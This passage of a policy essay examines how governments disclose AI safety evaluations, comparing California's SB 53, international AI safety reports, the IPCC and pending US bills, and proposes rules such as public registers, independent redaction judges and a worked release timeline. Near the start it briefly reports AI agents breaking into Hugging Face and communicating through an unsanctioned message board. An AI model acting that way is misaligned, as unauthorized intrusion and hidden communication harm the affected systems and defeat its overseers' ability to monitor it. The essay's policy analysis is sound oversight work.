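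Some of the most valuable information still goes only to officials. The large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. These summaries matter because nobody outside the company can use many of the most capable models. All developers covered by the law must report "critical safety incidents" to the office within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The state's public records law does not apply to these reports.

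The definition of an incident is also narrow, mostly requiring a death, an injury or an actual catastrophe. The main exception is a model that deceives its developer in a way that clearly increases catastrophic risk. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so OpenAI's duty to report it probably depended on whether the agents' behaviour counted as deception. Onwurah's letter describes the agents communicating through an unsanctioned message board, which might qualify. The break-in fits more easily into the European code's category of serious cybersecurity breaches.

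From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must report every year, in anonymised totals, to the governor and legislature on the incidents it has reviewed. But a hospital won't be able to learn from these totals which model was involved in an incident, and if only two or three developers had incidents, officials may have to make the report very vague to keep those developers anonymous.

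### Who controls the international reports

The governments that met at Bletchley Park in November 2023 for Britain's AI safety summit agreed to support a scientific report on the risks of advanced AI. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs the report. Representatives of 30 countries, the EU and the UN were involved in the interim version, published in May 2024. The AI Security Institute provided the secretariat.

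More than 100 experts contributed to the second full edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published that February. A panel of advisers nominated by governments and international organisations commented on drafts, but Bengio and the writers had the final say on the text. The report came out even though the United States declined to back this edition. If it had needed every government's approval, the United States could have blocked it or bargained over its wording.

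The report has two weaknesses as a substitute for government disclosure. First, it synthesises published evidence, so its conclusions can't take account of evaluations that governments keep secret. Second, no treaty requires it to continue, so Britain could stop providing the secretariat and other governments could stop nominating advisers.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a firmer basis, because the General Assembly created it by resolution in August 2025. Its 40 members serve as individuals, not as representatives of their countries, and no more than two can share a nationality or an employer. The secretary-general proposes the members and the Assembly appoints them, which it did in February 2026 over American opposition.

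The panel must produce a summary report every year for a UN meeting on AI governance, which was first due to take place in Geneva in July 2026. Its members write the text and governments do not vote on it, but governments set the panel's limits in advance. The panel may not recommend policies, and it covers only non-military AI, which excludes some of the risks that worry security officials most.

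### The climate panel's line-by-line approval

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gives governments far more control. Scientists write its long reports, but governments approve the short summary for policymakers line by line, by consensus. The scientists attend and can refuse wording that contradicts the full report. A government can therefore get an awkward finding deleted much more easily than it can get the finding replaced with a false one.

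In April 2014 governments met in Berlin to approve the summary of the IPCC's report on cutting emissions. The draft included figures that grouped countries by income and showed emissions growing fastest in the upper-middle-income group, which includes China. Several developing countries objected. The UN climate treaty gave a fixed list of richer countries most of the duty to cut emissions, and the developing countries feared that the income groups would be used to divide that duty differently. Governments deleted the figures. Robert Stavins, an economist who had led the chapter on international cooperation, complained that they had also removed almost everything controversial from the summary's section on that subject.

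The scientists disagreed about how much damage this did. David Victor and two other contributors regretted the loss of useful information about the sources of emissions. Navroz Dubash and two colleagues, who had also worked on the report, replied that there is no neutral way to group countries. Sorting them by income draws attention to recent growth in China, and sorting them by past emissions to Europe and the United States. On this view, the governments were objecting to a political choice that the scientists had made without fully realizing it.

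The deletions hid very little, because the figures stayed in the full report and its technical summary. Anyone could compare them with the approved text, and journalists did so within days. This is the main difference from Britain's ecosystem assessment, where even MPs could not read the longer version. Line-by-line approval also has a benefit that Bengio's report lacks, because governments find it harder to dismiss findings after agreeing to every sentence.

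The drawbacks would probably be greater for AI. An IPCC assessment takes five years or more, which is acceptable in climate science, but a summary of AI risks can be out of date within months. The leading AI developers are also concentrated in the United States and China, and either country could use a veto to protect its own companies.

| Body | Legal basis | Who decides on release | Deadline | Route of appeal |
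|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | None of its own; part of a department | AISI and its ministers | None | FOI request, then the Information Commissioner and a tribunal |
| EU AI Office | AI Act | European Commission | None for evaluations; must keep its list of models up to date | Document request, then the Ombudsman or General Court |
| California Office of Emergency Services | SB 53 | The office, within limits set by the law | Yearly from 1 January 2027 | None under public records law for incident reports |
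| International AI Safety Report | None; governments' agreement at a summit | The chair and writers | None in law; roughly yearly | None |
| UN scientific panel | General Assembly resolution | Its members | Yearly | None |
| IPCC | Two UN agencies set it up in 1988 | Governments approve the summary by consensus | None in law; every five to seven years | None, but the full report is public |

AISI has the weakest legal basis of the three government bodies, yet it has published the most useful findings about named models. The European and Californian authorities have better legal access to information, but their laws do more to protect developers' secrets than to provide for public warnings. A new British law could leave the public knowing less than it does now if it copied those confidentiality rules without adding a duty to publish.

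## Rules that could keep state AI evaluations candid and public

A duty to publish would not be enough on its own, because a government can easily get around it by running fewer tests, arguing for months about redactions or replacing the person in charge. Medicine, food safety, official statistics and software security have developed rules that make these tactics harder, and AI evaluators could adopt most of these rules.

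### A public register

Dye's model suggests that officials can hide a bad result most easily when outsiders aren't sure they have a result at all. The simplest remedy is for evaluators to add each test to a public list before they know its result.

The best-known public register of studies is in medicine. Since 2007, US law has required the sponsors of most drug trials to register them on a public website within 21 days of enrolling the first patient, and usually to post the results within a year of finishing. In 2020, Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre found that of 4,209 trials due to report results, only 41% had done so on time and 64% had done so at all. The government had not fined anyone. But without the register, nobody could have identified the roughly 1,500 trials whose results were missing.

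The British government has been bad at tracking its own research. Sir Stephen Sedley, a retired judge, found in 2016 that only four of 24 departments kept a standard register of the research they had commissioned.

Developers would object to a register that showed which unreleased models they had sent for testing. Google's Project Zero team, which looks for flaws in widely used software, has found a compromise for a similar problem. Since July 2025, it has announced the affected product and the deadline for a fix within a week of reporting a flaw to the vendor, but has withheld the technical details. An AI evaluator could also withhold the developer's name until the model's release, as long as each entry in the register gave the subject of the tests, the start date and a fixed publication date.

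Officials could still keep a test off the register by calling it informal. An auditor could catch this by comparing the register with the computer records of when testers used each model.

### A duty to test and publish

The law has to require tests as well as publication, because requiring only publication could lead officials to test less, as economists have shown for product tests. Britain's Climate Change Act 2008 requires ministers to give Parliament a climate risk assessment at least every five years, and they did so in 2012, 2017 and 2022. *Climate Risk Assessment* (2025), an Australian Senate committee report, recommended a similar law for Australia, with a government response within three months of each assessment. Such a duty is not foolproof, since the American government dismissed the contributors to its National Climate Assessment while the law still required the report.

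Five years is far too long for AI. A sensible law would have the evaluator test each of the most capable models before release and publish its conclusions within about 90 days, close to the three months the Covid-19 Inquiry recommended for reports on emergency exercises. The evaluator would need the power to obtain the models, which AISI lacks, and enough money to test them properly. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from June, would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI, ten times its current budget.

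A government could also comply with these rules by running only narrow or easy tests. The evaluator should therefore choose its own tests and list the dangers it did not test for.

### Letting the evaluator decide on release

Britain's Food Standards Agency, which Parliament created after the BSE crisis, can publish without a minister's permission. *Food Standards Act 1999, Section 19* (1999) lets it publish its advice to ministers and any other information it holds, whatever the source. It must first consider whether confidentiality outweighs the public interest, and it cannot publish anything another law forbids. According to the official notes to the *Food Standards Act 1999*, ministers can reject the agency's advice but "would normally be expected to explain their reasons".

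The agency has used its independence to name companies. In 2014 it tested supermarket chickens for campylobacter, a common cause of food poisoning. It delayed naming the supermarkets that summer after the poultry industry objected, but published the names in November. Over the first year of tests, 19% of the chickens were in the most contaminated category. By 2017 that share had fallen by more than half, partly because processors had begun trimming off the neck skin, which the agency used for its tests. AISI has often hidden developers' names in its reports on safeguards, so developers with weak safeguards have had less reason to catch up.

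However, the agency has the power to publish but no duty to do so. Ministers appoint its chair and can take subjects away from it, as they did in 2010 when they moved responsibility for nutrition in England to the health department. An AI evaluator with the same power would need to be legally separate from any ministry and have a director whom ministers could not easily remove. It could then probably publish a finding despite a confidentiality agreement with a developer, although the Official Secrets Act could still stop it from releasing classified material.

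### Fixed dates and little early access

Official statisticians have a good defence against ministers who want to release bad news on a convenient day. British statisticians normally announce a release date at least four weeks ahead, and ministers can usually see the figures no more than 24 hours early, which gives them time to prepare a response but very little time to argue about the text. The Office for National Statistics abolished early access to its own figures in July 2017, after an analysis suggested that the pound sometimes moved just before releases.

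AI evaluators could not copy this exactly, because a minister may need to act on a dangerous finding within hours. Evaluators should tell ministers about the danger immediately but show them the public report only a day before release.

Fixed publication dates do not protect the official who publishes. On 1 August 2025 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics released weak jobs figures on schedule. President Trump dismissed its head, Erika McEntarfer, the same day, claiming without evidence that the figures were rigged. The public got the figures, but her successors have more reason to fear publishing bad news. It would help to give the official who publishes AI evaluations a fixed term, allow dismissal only for misconduct or incapacity, and require a written explanation to the legislature for any dismissal.

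### A log of changes

Since 1993, a presidential order has required American agencies to show the public how each significant draft regulation changed during White House review, and which changes the reviewers asked for. In 2003, Congress's auditors reported that reviewers sometimes had the most influence in informal discussions before the formal review, when agencies did not have to record the changes.

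An AI evaluator could avoid that gap by saving a dated copy of the testers' conclusions before anyone outside the team sees them. It would then log every change an outsider requested, including by telephone, with the outsider's office and reasons. It would publish the log, minus any dangerous details, with the report. Such a log would have exposed Philip Cooney's edits to American climate reports without a whistleblower.

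The log could also expose criticism that officials ignored. In 2025 the US Energy Department published a report by five hand-picked researchers that challenged mainstream climate science. The department's own reviewers had called its findings "misleading" and "factually incorrect", but the public learned this only from emails released in a lawsuit, according to Scientific American's *Key U.S. science panels are being axed*. A log can't show what testers left out for fear of a minister's reaction, so they also need some protection at work.

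### An independent judge of redactions

Someone has to decide which details belong in a restricted annex, and it should not be the ministry that the report might embarrass.

In 1992 Congress gave a board of five private citizens the job of deciding what agencies could keep secret in records on President Kennedy's assassination. Agencies had to justify each redaction, and only the president could overrule the board. Between 1994 and 1998 the board ruled on more than 27,000 documents. But it allowed agencies to keep many passages secret until 2017, and presidents of both parties then postponed that deadline. The government did not release most of the remaining records until 2025.

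The most detailed current proposal has a weaker arrangement. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would make the largest AI developers hire licensed outside verifiers and publish each of their regular reports within 30 days. Developers could redact only what they reasonably needed to for reasons such as trade secrets or public safety, and would have to describe and justify each redaction. But only government lawyers or the Commerce Department's under secretary for AI security could challenge a redaction, not journalists or hospitals, and the under secretary would also settle the dispute. The bill would exempt the department's copies of the reports from freedom of information law.

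A judge with security clearance would be more independent than a Commerce official. To stop disputes from delaying publication, the law could require a ruling within 14 days and require the undisputed parts of the report to be released on time.

### Access for legislators

Members of a legislature can read the restricted annex and tell the public whether the published conclusions match it. This works only if the government can't stop them from speaking. Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee, the MPs and peers who oversee the intelligence agencies, is weak in this respect.

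The committee took evidence in secret for its inquiry into Russian interference. After agreeing redactions with the agencies, it sent its final report to Prime Minister Boris Johnson on 17 October 2019. The law requires the prime minister to confirm that publication will not harm the agencies' work. Dominic Grieve, the committee's chair, expected an answer within about ten days, but the government said such checks often took several weeks. Johnson had not cleared the report when Parliament dissolved on 6 November for a general election.

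Johnson cleared the report the day after winning the election in December. But the committee had ceased to exist when Parliament dissolved, and the government took until July 2020 to set up a new one. The report came out on 21 July, 278 days after Johnson received it. It criticised the government for not seeking evidence of Russian interference in the 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union, and found that nobody had commissioned an assessment of that risk.

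A committee overseeing AI evaluations would need a short deadline for clearing its reports, after which they could be published automatically, and a way to publish during an election. It should also have the right to say immediately that it has read an evaluation and whether the public version is fair, since a single sentence saying so could hardly help an attacker.

### Protection for staff

In 2022, staff at three American health agencies told auditors they had seen possible political interference in the response to Covid-19. The auditors recommended formal procedures for reporting it. In a follow-up report, GAO's *CARES Act* (2023), a panel of 11 experts suggested further safeguards. The health department had by then appointed an interim official to oversee scientific integrity, although the auditors did not assess how well such measures work. The experts distinguished asking an agency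 to speed up a project, which politicians may properly do, from distorting its science. Similarly, a minister could ask AISI to test a model sooner but not to change its findings.

Even a successful complaint may have little effect. In September 2019 President Trump wrongly said that Hurricane Dorian threatened Alabama, and the government's local forecasters corrected the claim. Their parent agency then issued an unsigned statement criticising them. An independent panel concluded in 2020 that the agency's acting head, Neil Jacobs, had violated its scientific integrity policy. Jacobs kept his job after the finding, and he became the agency's permanent head in 2025.

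Legal protection also depends on someone enforcing it. Federal employees who suffer retaliation can appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board, but from January 2017 to March 2022 the board had too few members to decide any appeals.

AI testers should be able to report interference directly to the legislators' committee and to whoever judges redactions, since both would be independent of the minister concerned. Company employees need protection too, because government testers may not know what a developer has kept from them. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bill to protect such employees in May 2025.

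### A second evaluator

Outside experts can check a government's conclusions, but a panel that depends on the government is easy to abolish or replace. Scientific American reports that the Trump administration ended more than 100 scientific advisory committees in 2025, and the health secretary replaced all 17 members of the main vaccine panel. After the Commerce Department abolished a committee of census experts, the members formed an independent committee and published their own recommendations.

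AI experts could form a group like this, but they would also need access to unreleased models. In 2025 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed legal protection for outsiders who test AI systems in good faith, which would help with models already on sale. For unreleased models, the FRONTIER Act would have developers give verifiers the access they need. Its main weakness is that developers would choose their own verifiers and could look for lenient ones, though the bill provides for rules against conflicts of interest. It would be safer for the evaluator to assign verifiers and pay them from a fee on all developers.

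The second evaluator should also be free to disagree in public. When experts disagreed in 2024 about whether famine had reached northern Gaza, readers could compare both analyses.

### Proposals in Congress and Parliament

American legislators have written several bills on AI testing, most of which deal much more with access to models than with publication. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would fine developers at least $1 million a day for refusing to take part in tests. The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) would instead establish CAISI in law and keep testing voluntary.

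| Proposal | Who would test or check | What would become public |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, September 2025 | Energy Department, in compulsory and partly classified tests | No duty to publish; reports go to developers and a yearly plan to Congress |
| Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act, February 2026 | CAISI, in voluntary tests | Tools and guidance; publishing test results is not among the listed functions |
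| Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, June 2026 draft | CAISI and licensed outside verifiers | Summaries that combine verifiers' findings; information from companies only with their consent |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text | Licensed outside verifiers | Each regular report, with redactions, within 30 days |

None of these has become law. The House Science Committee approved a bill in June to give CAISI a legal basis (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). In September, Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026). Members of both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026), and LegiScan's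 *FRONTIER Act* page lists it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a revised FRONTIER Act and two new proposals from the week of 4 December: a draft SAFE AI Act and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. But any bill that Congress has not passed when its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Separately, the White House has given leading developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

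British proposals are less detailed. The two parliamentary committees that reported on AI in autumn 2026 wanted stronger powers over developers, but the government has not introduced a bill. Since AISI already publishes more than CAISI, a short law giving AISI the Food Standards Agency's power and a deadline might be easier to start with than a complete system of AI regulation.

### Four objections

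Judging by the Federal Reserve's transcripts, the chilling effect on analysts seems to be worst in open discussion. An evaluator can limit it by publishing final conclusions in its own name while keeping the team's drafts and arguments private. The log of changes should therefore cover only requests from outside the team. Analysts also need protection within the organization, because they may fear their superiors more than the public.

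The fear that publication will lead to less testing is reasonable if testing is optional. A duty to test removes that option, and a register lets an auditor check that the tests took place. The tests could still be too narrow, and the second evaluator would be the most likely to notice.

Companies could also withdraw from testing. They can't easily do so if the law makes testing a condition of selling a model, but a developer might then skip a small market. Britain faces more of this risk than the United States or the European Union, and could reduce it by testing models jointly with one of them. Publishing the same kind of report on every developer would also help, since no company would look worse because it had cooperated. The June draft would reassure companies by letting them veto the release of information they had shared, but this could keep the most important findings secret.

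*Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) proposes a centre where AI companies and intelligence agencies would share classified information about threats, with a ban on using it to punish the companies. The ban is a sensible compromise for reports of suspicious users. But if it also covered the government's own test results, a developer could gain protection from regulators by handing over a dangerous model for testing.

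The most serious objection to publishing evaluations is that they could help attackers. A restricted annex only partly answers this, because even a bare conclusion can be useful to criminals. Staged release addresses more of the problem by first informing the people who can reduce the danger. Project Zero normally gives software makers 90 days to fix a flaw before it publishes the details. In 2021, software makers took 52 days on average to fix flaws, down from about 80 three years earlier, so a firm deadline may have encouraged them to work faster. Hersman also suggests preparing less classified versions of sensitive reports and lowering the reports' classification after a set time, which could stop an annex from staying secret out of habit.

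Staged release works less well for a model that anyone can download, so the evaluator would have to test it before release, while the developer can still change its plans.

### A worked example

Suppose an evaluator with all these powers tests an unreleased model and finds that it can break into well-defended company networks without human help when its safeguards are switched off. The developer plans to release the model in about three months. In the timetable below, day 0 is the day the testers confirm the finding. The dates are illustrative, although several of the early ones follow deadlines in the FRONTIER Act.

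| Day | Who learns what | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|
| –20 | The evaluator and developer know that testing has begun | A numbered register entry: cyber tests of an unnamed model, with results due on day 90 |
| 0 | The evaluator's director receives the finding, and the team saves a dated copy | No change |
| 1 | The developer and the national cyber defence agency receive the full results | No change |
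| 3 | The minister and the legislators' committee receive the conclusions in confidence | No change |
| 7 | Software makers learn which flaws the model exploited; hospitals, banks and power companies learn what to fix; a second evaluator gets the model | No change |
| 14 | The evaluator receives the developer's plan for safeguards | No change |
| 21 | The developer learns whether its plan is adequate; the committee receives the second evaluator's results | No change |
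| 30 | Everyone else learns that the danger exists | A short notice that an unnamed model can break into well-defended networks, with advice on security |
| 60 | The evaluator has retested the model with its new safeguards, and the judge has ruled on redactions | No change |
| 89 | The minister sees the final text | No change |
| 90 | Everyone can read the conclusions | The full public report |

The notice on day 30 is the hardest choice because criminals learn from it that such a model exists. But they cannot use the model yet, and the notice doesn't name the developer or describe the method. The notice also reaches the thousands of small organisations that no confidential warning could cover. If software makers needed longer to fix a critical flaw, the evaluator could ask the judge to delay the notice, and the register would show the delay.

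On day 90, the public would learn the names of the model and its developer, how often the attacks succeeded with safeguards on and off, roughly what they cost, and how confident the testers were. The report would include the developer's reply, the second evaluator's view, the log of changes, and a description of anything the evaluator withheld. The attack route, the prompts, and any unfixed flaws would stay in the annex, which the judge would review every six months.

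Some events would bring publication forward. If the developer wanted to release the model on day 60, the conclusions would have to come out the same day, so that customers could read them before relying on the model. If someone stole the model, the conclusions would have to come out immediately to warn defenders. To delay the report beyond day 90, a minister would have to persuade the judge, who could grant at most 30 extra days.

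Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, the public would be informed less predictably. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend the model for up to 45 days with a provisional order, and would have to notify committees of Congress within three days, but would not have to tell the public. A longer suspension would require a final order, which the secretary would have to publish, so the public might learn of the danger about 50 days after the verifier found it.

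If the secretary issued no final order, the public could wait much longer. The verifier would describe the danger in a special report, but the bill requires developers to publish only the regular reports, which verifiers must produce at least every six months. If the finding came just after a regular report, the public might not see the next one for about seven months, unless the developer released the model first and described the risk in the safety report that the bill requires at launch. Congress could close most of this gap by applying the 30-day publication rule to special reports too.
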